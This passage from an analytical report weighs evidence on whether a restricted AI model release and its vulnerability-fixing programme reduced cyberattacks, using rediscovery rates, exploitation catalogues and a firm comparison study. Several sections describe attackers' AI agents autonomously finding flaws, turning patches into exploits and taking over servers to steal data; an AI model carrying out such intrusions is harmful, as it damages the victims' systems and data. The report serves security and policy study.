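The outside firms had reviewed only 17 per cent of the candidates and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those. Anthropic prioritizes findings it considers serious, so the unreviewed candidates may be of lower quality. A confirmed finding may also need no fix. Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if someone else had already reported the bug or the maintainer declines to fix it, for instance because no attacker could normally reach the affected code.

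Claude rates flaws as more severe than maintainers do. Garrity found that, of the findings both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Anthropic explains that projects have their own rules for severity, which Claude does not see. The outside firms' ratings fall somewhere between the two. In May, of the 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, reviewers also rated 1,094 (62.4 per cent) high or critical. By November, Anthropic could show that Claude and the firms had given the same rating to 88 per cent of 1,868 findings. That sample includes only findings in the ledger, which probably underrepresents those the firms had downgraded, because Anthropic reports serious flaws first.

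Curl, whose code is unusually well searched, fared worse than either figure suggests. Only one of the first five findings proved to be a vulnerability. Anthropic then sent more reports, and by November curl had published 34 of them. Its maintainers had rejected 19 of those, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet judged the other nine. The volume of reports has changed how curl handles them. Cornelißen reports that since 26 October it has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, where attackers can read them before a fix exists.

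Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so the head start contributed nothing to those fixes. These cases also raise the question of how often someone else finds the same flaw.

### Would somebody else have found the flaw?

A fix prevents an attack only if an attacker would have found and used the flaw before somebody fixed it anyway. Estimates of how often a second party independently discovers the same flaw, known as rediscovery, therefore matter as much as the number of fixes. The two best-known estimates are both from 2017 and differ by a factor of two or more.

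The lower one comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation. They examined 207 zero-days, here meaning flaws that their finders had kept secret, supplied by a company that trades in them. The study defines the "collision rate" as the percentage of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. According to CyberScoop, the rate was 0.87 per cent after 90 days, about 5.7 per cent after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years. On average, a flaw lasted 6.9 years before someone else found and disclosed it.

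*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked instead at flaws reported to software developers. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second, independent party also reported it. In practice this meant before a patch came out, because there is little reason to report a flaw that has already been fixed. Of 2,679 mostly serious vulnerabilities, 340 (12.7 per cent) were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8 per cent for the browser Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for the phone system Android, but only 3.5 per cent (two flaws out of 57) for the cryptography library OpenSSL. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

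Both studies drew criticism. The blogger hboeck objected that RAND would not name the company behind its data, that the company had a stake in the results, and that 20 to 30 flaws had been removed as too sensitive. RAND had no data on which flaws adversaries knew about, so it used public discoveries as a stand-in, which it acknowledged was a "weak assumption".

The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported the Harvard group's original estimate that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws are rediscovered within a year. Herr and Schneier (2017) then corrected the group's paper in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitting that many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice. They also withdrew a claim that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days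 detected in use each year.

Much of the remaining difference comes from what the two studies measured. A company that sells exploits wants flaws that will stay secret, and may pick unusually obscure ones. People who report bugs to Google or Mozilla often search the same code at the same time with the same tools. Glasswing's open-source scans are more like those bug searches, because they target popular code that many others now search with AI. But Herr and colleagues could not see rediscoveries made after a patch or by criminals who kept quiet, so their figure is probably too low even for its own time. Neither study measured how often attackers in particular find a flaw.

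AI should have raised the rate at which different people find the same flaw, because it lets many more people search the same code thoroughly. So far the evidence is a handful of cases, not a measured rate. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* described an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidates at the pace of its first two months, and he expected other researchers with AI tools to find many of the same flaws in that time. The 18 early patches are consistent with this, although a maintainer can also remove a flaw by accident while rewriting code.

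If nearly a quarter of the entries in Anthropic's ledger repeat another entry, Claude models keep finding the same bugs, and an attacker with an equally good model might well find them too. The figure is not a rediscovery rate, though, because those searches all used one company's models and methods.

### From fixes to averted exploitation

A rough conversion from fixes to averted exploitation multiplies four quantities:

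exploited flaws averted = fixes × share others would have found × share of known flaws that attackers exploit × share of users who install the fix in time

Attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of published vulnerabilities, according to records of real attacks. If others would have found all 217 fixed flaws, and every user installed the fixes in time, the fixes kept attackers from exploiting about three of the flaws (217 × 0.014 = 3.04). The table relaxes both assumptions and covers one year. Where only half of users are protected, each flaw that attackers would have exploited counts as half a flaw.

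| Share of flaws others would have found | All users install in time | Half install in time |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5.7% (RAND) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Using Anthropic's count of 629 patches would multiply every entry by 2.9. Assuming that every flaw would be rediscovered, instead of using RAND's rediscovery rate, would multiply the result by more than 17. The rediscovery rate therefore matters more than the number of fixes, which VulnCheck and Anthropic dispute, but nobody has measured that rate since AI tools became common.

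The table is also too optimistic because it leaves out the harm patches can do. Anyone can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, which exposes users who have not updated to attacks that might otherwise never have happened. Suppose half of users are slow to install all 217 patches. Attackers would exploit about three of the newly public flaws against that half, which is equivalent to exploiting 1.5 flaws against everyone. At a rediscovery rate of 12.7 per cent, leaving the flaws alone would have led to only 0.4 exploited flaws during the year, so the patches would have done more harm than good in that year. On these assumptions, patching reduces harm within the year only if the share of flaws that others would have found is larger than the share of users who remain unprotected.

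Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that finding and patching vulnerabilities had little long-term value. In response, Andy Ozment examined Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and found that slightly under 8 per cent of the flaws had more than one independent discoverer. The case for patching gets stronger over longer periods, because an installed patch keeps working while the chance of rediscovery rises, and as attackers obtain better models. If most of the flaws would have been found within a year of GLM-5.3's release, a patch from June was worth far more than the 2017 rates imply, provided users had installed it by then. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to the rating agency Moody's, exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

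The rate of 1.4 per cent may be too low, because Anthropic's scans cover some of the world's most widely used software, which is a more attractive target than the average program. But the figures also include flaws found by Claude models other than Mythos Preview. Defenders could have found some of these with models that were already public, so fixing those flaws should not count as a benefit of the restricted release.

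VulnCheck's data provide a partial check on the 1.4 per cent figure. Its list of vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic is longer than the ledger's list of fixes because it also draws on public advisories and changes to the Linux kernel. By November the list contained 442 CVEs, and attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45 per cent. At the usual rate, they would have exploited about six. One of the two was a flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let anyone read a site's database without logging in.

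The low number of attacks could mean that Anthropic's findings are of little use to attackers, as VulnCheck concludes. It could also be because the flaws were fixed quickly, or because attackers have had only a few months to use many of them. The dates of the two attacks would help to distinguish these explanations. If attackers struck before the patch, they had found the flaw independently and the fix came too late, but if they struck afterwards, they may have used the patch to find it.

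## What can records of real attacks, or their absence, show?

An attack appears in public records of exploited flaws only if someone notices the break-in, works out which flaw the attacker used and reports it. Some attacks are missed at each step. The records also leave out attacks that exploit no flaw, such as logins with stolen passwords. These records still come closest to measuring harm, and VulnCheck's case against Project Glasswing relies partly on them.

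### How an attack becomes a record

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the best-known catalogue of exploited flaws. CISA is a different body from CAISI, which tests AI models. It lists a flaw only if the flaw has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy such as a patch. The list is short because US federal agencies must fix every listed flaw by a deadline.

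VulnCheck keeps a longer catalogue that draws on many outside sources. In the first half of 2026, 79 organisations were each the first to report exploitation of at least one listed flaw (Garrity, 2026, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Patchstack, which protects WordPress websites, was first for 70 flaws, and CISA for 19.

Some of the evidence comes from decoys, or honeypots, which are machines that people put on the internet to attract attacks. VulnCheck's decoys run real vulnerable software. In the same half-year, they recorded attacks using 61 of the flaws in the company's catalogue, only 12 of which CISA had listed. Decoys can also detect attempts to use a flaw before it is published. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* describes how Amazon's decoy network, MadPot, did this for a flaw in Citrix systems. But decoys mainly catch attackers who scan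 the internet for any vulnerable machine, since a group that wants one particular bank's files has no reason to attack a decoy.

Every day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe attempts to exploit each published CVE within the next 30 days. It uses a statistical model based on past attacks and features of each flaw, such as its age and whether exploit code is public. If 200 newly published flaws have an average score of 0.5 per cent, investigators should expect to see attempts to exploit about one of them in the next 30 days, and they can compare that forecast with what happens. To estimate the value of giving defenders a head start, however, they need the probability that attackers would have found and used a flaw if defenders had never looked for it. EPSS doesn't estimate this because it scores only flaws that are already public.

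Counts of exploited flaws vary widely by source. *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026), from Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on hackers, reports 215 for the six months in which VulnCheck counted 495. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an even lower figure from Google, an average of 18 a month.

| Who counted | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws per month | Change |
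|---|---|---:|---|
| VulnCheck | January–June | 83 | up 10% on the previous six months |
| Recorded Future | January–June | 36 | up 34% on a year earlier |
| Google | January–August | 18 | up 71% on the 2025 average |

All three counts rose, but the highest is more than four times the lowest, and each company compared 2026 with a different earlier period. Anyone claiming that attacks rose or fell after April 2026 therefore has to compare counts from the same catalogue. None of these figures measures the damage, because a flaw that attackers used once counts the same as one they used against hundreds of companies.

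### Why the ratio fell

VulnCheck's most quoted figure is the ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones. It peaked at 2.7 per cent in the second half of 2023 and was down to 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. That sounds like good news, but attackers used more flaws than before. The number of exploited flaws grew by 10 per cent from one half-year to the next, while the number of published flaws grew by 45 per cent. Garrity's percentages imply roughly these totals:

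second half of 2025: 450 exploited / 24,400 published = 1.8%

first half of 2026: 495 exploited / 35,400 published = 1.4%

If researchers had published no more flaws than in the previous half-year, and attackers had used the same 495, the ratio would have risen to 2.0 per cent. The ratio can fall just because researchers publish many more flaws that attackers ignore.

The ratio isn't the probability that a newly published flaw will be exploited, either. The 495 flaws are those for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in that half-year, and many of them were old. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) breaks them down by the time between publication and the first evidence:

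| Time from publication to first evidence | Flaws | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1–31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 156 | 32% |
| 1–4 years | 93 | 19% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11% |

The median time fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, but the change was mostly among flaws that had been public for more than a month. About 200 flaws had evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, and the share that attackers had exploited by the day of publication fell from 28.9 to 23.4 per cent. Attackers may have exploited the older flaws sooner, perhaps with the help of AI, but the median would also fall if security companies reported attacks faster or if fewer very old flaws entered the catalogue.

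### Flaws that AI found

Garrity also combined his list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list from researchers at Berkeley. Together they contained 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, which is close to the general ratio of 1.4 per cent. Garrity concluded that the data do not suggest AI-found flaws are inherently more likely to be exploited. With only 14 cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.2 per cent.

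For Glasswing, Garrity traced 126 published CVEs to Anthropic's findings, and attackers had used one of them. If attackers used these flaws at the same rate as flaws in general, the expected number would be 1.8. At that rate, there would still be a nearly even chance of seeing one or none, so this result can't show that Anthropic's findings are less useful to attackers than other flaws.

Attackers can exploit a flaw that AI found without using AI themselves. According to Mascellino, an autonomous agent from the company Hacktron AI discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more followed within seven days. The flaw counts as AI-found and exploited even if none of those groups used AI.

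The comparison group is also unreliable, because finders don't always mention that they used AI, and any AI-found flaws that go uncredited are counted as ordinary ones. Google thinks public data undercount AI-found flaws. The two groups also differ in seriousness. Of the flaws Google thought AI had probably found, 50 per cent let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the others. Google suggests this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at critical software.

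Garrity called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", though he also called its impact real and said it was too early to know how exploitation would develop. His data cover the half-year that ended on 30 June, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and about two months before attackers could download GLM-5.3. Low exploitation in those months can't show that the danger was exaggerated, because it is also what we would expect if the restriction was delaying attackers.

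### Late and uneven records

Recent flaws look safer than they are because attackers have had little time to use them and investigators have had little time to notice. According to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026), Glasswing began in April and the rival programmes from Microsoft and OpenAI began in May, so none ran for the whole half-year. If newly published flaws follow the pattern in VulnCheck's breakdown, only about 39 per cent of those that attackers eventually use will show any evidence of it after a month, and about 70 per cent after a year. Even these shares are probably too high, because far more flaws are being published now than a few years ago, so young flaws are overrepresented in the breakdown.

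The age of the flaws can change whether Glasswing appears to have reduced attacks. By November, attackers had used two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, compared with about six expected at the usual rate. Chance would produce two or fewer only about 5 per cent of the time. But if the flaws were so new that only 39 per cent of their eventual exploitation had come to light, the expected number would fall to 2.4, and chance would produce two or fewer more than half the time.

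The dates in a catalogue often record when someone discovered an attack, which can be long after it happened. Recorded Future found that evidence of exploitation appeared a median of 31 days after disclosure, but the average was 564 days because some of the flaws were many years old. A flaw catalogued in June 2026 may have been in use since 2024, which would put it in the period before the restriction. Errors in the other direction are also common. For 20 of Recorded Future's 215 flaws, decoys had recorded activity before the public disclosure. CJ Moses of Amazon reports a similar case from October 2026, when MadPot recorded an attempt to use the PHP2Shell flaw four days before its disclosure.

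Coverage also depends on who is looking for attacks. Garrity traces much of the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to WordPress plugins. Three WordPress security companies had begun assigning far more CVE identifiers to flaws in these plugins. Software for managing websites now accounts for a third of VulnCheck's new entries. VulnCheck itself issued the identifiers for 34 of the 495 flaws, so part of the count reflects its own effort. Attacks are easier to miss when no security company specialises in the affected product, or when they occur in countries where few security companies have customers or sensors. A break-in at a regional hospital that cannot afford investigators may never appear in public records.

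Records with these biases could still show a trend if the biases stayed constant, but Glasswing may have changed them. It made security companies look harder for AI-enabled attacks, which could increase the number of recorded attacks even if the true number fell.

### Did the attacker use AI?

A victim's records show which requests reached a server. The requests look the same whether a person or a model wrote the exploit, so for most attacks the records don't show which tools the attacker used.

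In May 2026, Google reported what it considered the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to write an exploit for an unknown flaw. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but that errors in their implementation probably interfered. Google inferred the use of AI from clues in the code. According to Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*, it thought the criminals were unlikely to have used Claude Mythos. The case shows that attackers were trying to build such exploits with other models, but it is weak evidence of harm because the plan may well have failed.

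Recorded Future judged that in the first half of 2026, AI mostly added to attackers' existing methods. Attackers used it for narrow tasks such as writing decoy code. One Android malware program, PromptSpy, used Google's Gemini model to interpret the phone's screen so that it could stay installed on different devices. Most of the malware fell into the lower levels of Recorded Future's scale, well short of an attack that runs by itself.

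By the autumn, some attacks did run mostly by themselves. The best-documented one began on 8 September and targeted universities in East Asia. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes how a group that Amazon links to China gave AI agents a list of addresses and the goal of gaining control of a machine. The agents spent about 16 hours on one server without success. They then collected some 80 real usernames from staff directories and research papers and tried more than 30,000 combinations of names and passwords, which also failed. Finally, they found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program and went from exploring the program to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. In a later session, they used the flaw to take full control.

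Google described another case in November. A program called exploit_agent compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, worked out what the patch had corrected, wrote an exploit and ran it without human involvement. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that the server hosting the program also held data stolen from victims. As of two months earlier, Google had not seen any fully autonomous attack of this kind. The case is a real example of the risk that published patches create for users who are slow to install them.

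*AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports a third break-in, at DIVD, a Dutch organisation that warns companies about vulnerabilities. An AI agent combined two previously unknown flaws in the helpdesk software Zammad, gained full control within seconds and stole data.

Amazon and Google learned about the September campaign and exploit_agent because the attackers had left their own servers open to the internet. Amazon could read the operator's instructions and the agents' output. More careful attackers would have looked like ordinary hackers in the records, or not appeared at all. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers, and nobody can tell from them how common AI-built exploits are. Decoys may help. Moses reports that in October and early November the MadPot decoys captured requests from attackers' AI agents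 that contained the agents' working memory. This is much more direct evidence of AI use than the style of a piece of code.

To connect any of these attacks to a staged release, investigators would also need to know which model the attacker used and whether an older one would have failed. The university campaign began about a week after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. That is roughly when such attacks should have started if the restriction had been holding them back until an equivalent model arrived, but the timing of one campaign could easily be a coincidence. Another reason not to read too much into dates is that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, twice the monthly average for 2026, although GLM-5.3's weights were unavailable for nearly all of that month.

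### What a quiet period can mean

Attacks continued after April 2026, so silence here must mean the absence of a particular kind of attack. Suppose a developer restricts a model because it fears attacks that shut down power grids, and no one records such an attack for six months. There are at least six possible explanations, and several can be true at once.

| Explanation of the silence | What else one would expect to see |
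|---|---|
| The restriction worked | Attackers try with weaker tools and fail, and attacks begin once they get an equivalent model |
| The capability is overrated | Authorised testers with the model also fail against well-defended grids |
| Attackers already had a substitute | Public models do as well as the restricted one in fair tests |
| Attackers were not interested | Groups that could attack a grid choose other targets or easier methods |
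| Attacks happened but nobody detected them | Later investigations find old break-ins |
| Attackers are still preparing | Investigators find hidden access to grid networks that no one has used yet |

If attackers had a substitute for the restricted model and still didn't attack, something other than the restriction stopped them. By October 2026, skilled people had capable substitutes for some tasks. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW, using a public OpenAI model, took six days to build a chain of three Chrome flaws that let it run code on Windows.

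There is also good evidence that many attackers don't need new capabilities. In one campaign that Recorded Future examined, the attackers broke in through 13 different flaws, dating from 2016 to 2025, and then used the same six tools. Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on flaws with published patches than to hunt for unknown ones. If criminals can make money from old flaws and unpatched machines, they may show little interest in a model whose main advantage is building exploits for new flaws.

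The table includes some observations from outside attack records, such as misuse that AI companies detect on their own services and attacks on the firms that had early access. Without such evidence, we could not distinguish the six explanations, because they all predict the same empty attack record.

### The rule of three

Silence does set a limit on how frequent an event can be. Suppose attacks happen independently at a constant average rate of *r* per month. The probability of seeing none in *n* months is e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the silence, set this probability to 5 per cent:

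e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = 2.996/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If no events occur in *n* periods, the upper limit of the rate, with 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/*n* per period. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After six months without an attack, the limit is about 3/6 per month, or one attack every two months, so the record is compatible with a true average of six attacks a year.

That assumes investigators would have noticed every attack. If they notice only a share *d* of them in time, the limit becomes 3/(*nd*). After six months with no noticed attacks, the limit is one attack a month if investigators notice half of them, and five a month if they notice one in ten. The rule also assumes that the rate stays the same. When better models are spreading to attackers, a limit based on past months is a poor guide to future ones.

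More importantly, the limit applies only to the attack rate while the developer restricted the model, not to the rate that would have followed an unrestricted release. Suppose an analyst had predicted two attacks a month after an unrestricted release. If that had been the true rate during the restriction, the chance of six months without an attack would have been about six in a million. But six such months wouldn't refute the analyst, who made no prediction about a restricted release.

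For rare catastrophes, even that constraint is nearly useless. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an event happens less than once a century on average would take 300 years without one. Biological attacks are the clearest example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restricting a biology model lowers the chance of an engineered epidemic from 1 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent. A year without an epidemic then has a probability of 99.9 per cent with the restriction and 99 per cent without it. Someone who began the year 50 per cent confident that the restriction had this effect, rather than none, should be less than a quarter of a percentage point more confident after a year with no epidemic. Yet if the epidemic would kill ten million people, the restriction saves 90,000 lives a year on average, a benefit that decades of records might not reveal.

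### Two ways to misread silence

The absence of attacks does not show that a precaution was unnecessary. If a restriction or a wave of patches stops the attacks people warned about, the warnings will look exaggerated afterwards. People who then conclude that the danger was hype may release the next dangerous model too freely.

It's equally wrong to credit a precaution with preventing something that was never going to happen. Nobody shut down a country's power grid with GPT-2, but OpenAI's staged release deserves no credit for that. A developer that takes every month without an attack as proof that a restriction worked can never discover that it was pointless, and may keep withholding useful tools from defenders. Developers also have a motive to make this mistake, because calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive.

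It may be reasonable to take a precaution against an irreversible catastrophe without any proof that the precaution works. But the reason for doing so is the size of the possible harm, and the absence of recorded attacks adds almost nothing to that argument.

Once attackers get an equivalent model, the explanations start to predict different outcomes. If attacks then increase sharply, the restriction had probably been holding them back. If they don't, the capability may have been overrated, defenders may have fixed the important flaws in time, or attackers may still be preparing. By early December 2026, GLM-5.3's weights had been out for about three months and Kimi K3.1 Pro's for only a few weeks. In VulnCheck's records, half of the exploited flaws show no evidence of an attack until more than 80 days after they are published.

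## What did comparing firms with and without early access find?

Attack records alone can't show what would have happened without Project Glasswing, but firms that never received the restricted model give a rough idea. In November 2026, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London published a comparison of firms with and without access. It is good evidence that firms with access disclosed many more flaws, but it doesn't establish whether they suffered fewer attacks.

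His method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group that got access with the change in a group that did not. The averages below are disclosed vulnerabilities per firm per month, from his data.

| | Six months before | Six months after | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 13 firms with access | 29.2 | 115.5 | × 3.96 |
| 267 Chinese firms without access | 0.59 | 0.72 | × 1.23 |

Some of the fourfold rise might have happened without the model, so a simple before-and-after comparison could overstate the model's effect. The Chinese firms' growth serves as an estimate of how much would have happened anyway. Firms with access disclosed about 3.2 times (3.96/1.23) as many flaws as they would have if their disclosures had grown at the Chinese firms' rate. The textbook version of this method subtracts one change from the other instead of dividing the growth factors. Subtraction makes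 little sense here, because a change of 0.13 flaws a month at a small Chinese firm doesn't indicate how many more flaws Microsoft would have disclosed without access.

### The design

The 13 firms are IBM, which joined in May 2026, and the 12 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic itself. Mosk chose Chinese firms for the comparison because Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese majority ownership from all its models since September 2025. None of them could join Glasswing at any point, whereas many other firms may have joined in June. He followed both groups from October 2025 to September 2026 and estimated this equation:

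log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public that month. Access is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect accounts for permanent differences between firms, such as Microsoft shipping far more code than the router maker Tenda, and the month effect accounts for changes shared by all firms in a given month. β is the remaining change for firms with access. Using a logarithm makes β a measure of proportional growth. The equation adds 1 to N because many firms disclose no flaws in a given month and zero has no logarithm.

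β measures the effect of access only if both groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate. Nobody can check this directly, since it concerns the counterfactual, but Mosk could check whether it had held earlier. When he ran the same comparison with a pretend launch in April 2025, a placebo test, he found a change of −3 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero. Nor did the groups diverge significantly in the months before March 2026, when partners began using the model. Those monthly estimates are noisy, though, and a fairly large divergence could have gone unnoticed.

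### How much disclosures rose

Mosk's estimate of β is 0.784, which corresponds to a rise of about 120 per cent in disclosed flaws (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19). Before the launch, a Glasswing firm disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month, so this is about 36 more per firm each month.

This is well below the 3.2-fold rise calculated from the averages because the equation gives every firm equal weight, so JPMorganChase, which disclosed no flaws, counts as much as Google. The firms' actual disclosures rose by 86 per firm per month, and Google and Microsoft accounted for about 70 per cent of that. Mosk also found a roughly threefold rise using a method that gives more weight to firms that disclosed many flaws.

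Because only 13 firms had early access, one unusual firm could move the result, and ordinary margins of error can be far too narrow. Mosk also estimated the effect separately for each of the 13 firms and tested whether the average differed from zero. Chance would produce an average that far from zero only about 0.2 per cent of the time, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a rise of 40 per cent to one of more than 240 per cent. He tried 12 methods of calculating the uncertainty, and only one gave an interval that included zero. Leaving out any single firm made little difference.

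The increase included serious flaws. The number of high-impact flaws, meaning those with above-median potential damage, rose about two and a half times, or by about 23 per firm per month. The number of flaws that an attacker can exploit over the internet without a password doubled. The firms weren't just publishing a backlog of old reports. The median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited longer than three months did not change.

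### Why another comparison gives 40 per cent

Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms from outside China, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and Cloudflare. Relative to these firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40 per cent, and in one of his tests the rise was not clearly different from zero. The table shows this result alongside the others.

| Comparison | Months after launch | Rise in disclosures |
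|---|---:|---:|
| 267 Chinese firms (main estimate) | 6 | 119% |
| 27 best-known Chinese firms only | 6 | about 90% |
| Chinese firms, removing the Glasswing firms' own trend since 2024 | 6 | 99% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for a separate jump in February 2026 | 6 | 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | 2 | 40% |

Part of the difference is due to timing. Mosk ended the comparison with the 26 firms in May because some of them may have joined Glasswing in June. The effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller at first. Relative to those firms, disclosures were 27 per cent above their February level in the first month of access and 68 per cent above it in the second.

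Some of the comparison firms already had the model. If they used it, the difference between the groups shrinks and the estimate is too low. Oracle says it had access to Mythos Preview and to OpenAI's most capable models for cybersecurity. Anthropic reported on 22 May that Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, had found 2,000 bugs. Oracle's disclosures rose from 28 a month before the launch to 67 in April and May, and to more than 700 a month from June. Some of those flaws may only have become public sooner, because Oracle switched from quarterly to monthly patches in May.

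Disclosure counts can miss many of the flaws that firms find. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs but had no newly published CVEs in April or May, perhaps because it runs much of the affected software itself and can fix it without telling customers to install anything. The 13 firms' roughly 470 additional disclosures a month are also few compared with the more than ten thousand serious flaws that all of Anthropic's partners found in the first month. Early access therefore probably increased discovery more than it increased disclosure.

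But the Chinese comparison probably overstates what Mythos Preview added. Chinese firms could not use any of the leading American models, including GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April. The 120 per cent figure therefore includes any benefit the 13 firms got from public American models that spring. The 26 large firms could also use those public models, so the comparison with them comes closer to isolating the effect of Mythos Preview. Cloudflare found that other leading models, run with the same supporting software, discovered "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" but failed to combine them into working attacks.

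Mosk tried to deal with this problem in the February row of the table. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, and Mosk allowed the Glasswing firms a separate rise from then on. This lowered the estimated effect of Mythos Preview to 63 per cent. That estimate may be too low, because partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, and some of its early effect would count towards the February rise.

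### Firms chosen by Anthropic

Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software producers as partners, rather than a random set of firms. These companies have big security teams and, in several cases, their own AI. The firm effects remove the permanent advantage of being large, but they don't correct for a large firm adopting every new tool faster than a router maker does. The 2025 placebo test can't rule out this explanation either, because these firms' own AI systems improved sharply in 2026.

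Google is the clearest example. In early 2026 it built a system that uses its Gemini model to search the Chrome browser's code, and it later extended the system to work with other companies' models. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that two successive versions of Chrome fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Google was a Glasswing partner throughout, but SecurityWeek's *Google’s Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI* says it is unclear which model found the flaws. Google did not answer the outlet's questions about this.

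Microsoft (2026) attributes its own surge partly to outside researchers working with AI and partly to a scanning system that combines several models, codenamed MDASH, which it announced in May. According to CyberScoop, Microsoft's June update fixed a record 206 vulnerabilities, and the company then warned customers to expect many more as it used MDASH more widely. Google and Microsoft account for most of the additional flaws, so it matters a great deal how much of this work their systems could have done without Mythos Preview, which neither company has disclosed.

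Mosk's data on who found the flaws raise the same doubt. A Glasswing firm's own staff found about 4 of its published flaws a month before access and 32 a month after. This is the best evidence that access helped, but it explains only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outside the firm also tripled, from 18 to 54 a month, and no source names who found the remaining flaws. Some of the outside finders worked for Anthropic or another partner, but reports from individual researchers with no known employer also tripled, and Glasswing gave independent researchers no access.

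Ordinary AI tools are the most likely explanation. Google reports that it received more bug reports for Chrome in 2026 by March than in all of 2025. If researchers using public models were sending such reports mainly to the makers of the most popular software, disclosures by Glasswing firms would have grown faster than those by Chinese firms even if Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview to itself.

### What the Chinese firms add

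Chinese law could also bias the comparison. Since September 2021, it has required firms to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days and barred researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. A constant difference in rules doesn't bias the estimate, because the firm effects remove it. But if the authorities had become stricter in April 2026, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the estimated effect of Glasswing would be too large.

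Mosk found no sign that Chinese firms were holding back flaws. The number of flaws they published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month. Outsiders can get an identifier for a flaw in a Chinese product from an independent body without the firm's cooperation, and more of them would probably do so if firms were holding back. The share published this way barely changed, from 63 to 61 per cent. This check would miss flaws that never reached any public database.

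A more practical weakness is that five firms, three of them router makers, account for about two thirds of the Chinese flaws. Outsiders find many of these flaws, and one independent body, VulDB, issued 44 per cent of the Chinese firms' identifiers. VulDB issued 172 identifiers for Chinese products in April but 18 in July, before its output recovered in August. A summer slowdown at VulDB would make the Glasswing firms' growth look larger by comparison.

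### Fixing, and where outside researchers went

If firms find flaws faster than they can repair them, a head start mainly produces a longer backlog of unrepaired flaws. Mosk looked for a slowdown in repairs in the records of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers. Relative to other firms, the Glasswing firms took no longer to fix these flaws than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributions, which pass corrected code on to their users, still issued the typical fix within a day.

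Both measures include only flaws that somebody eventually disclosed. A firm with a thousand unrepaired discoveries would look just as fast as before, as long as it promptly fixed the flaws that outsiders reported. Mosk thinks such a backlog may exist because the partners have found many more flaws than they have published. His data also don't show when users installed the fixes.

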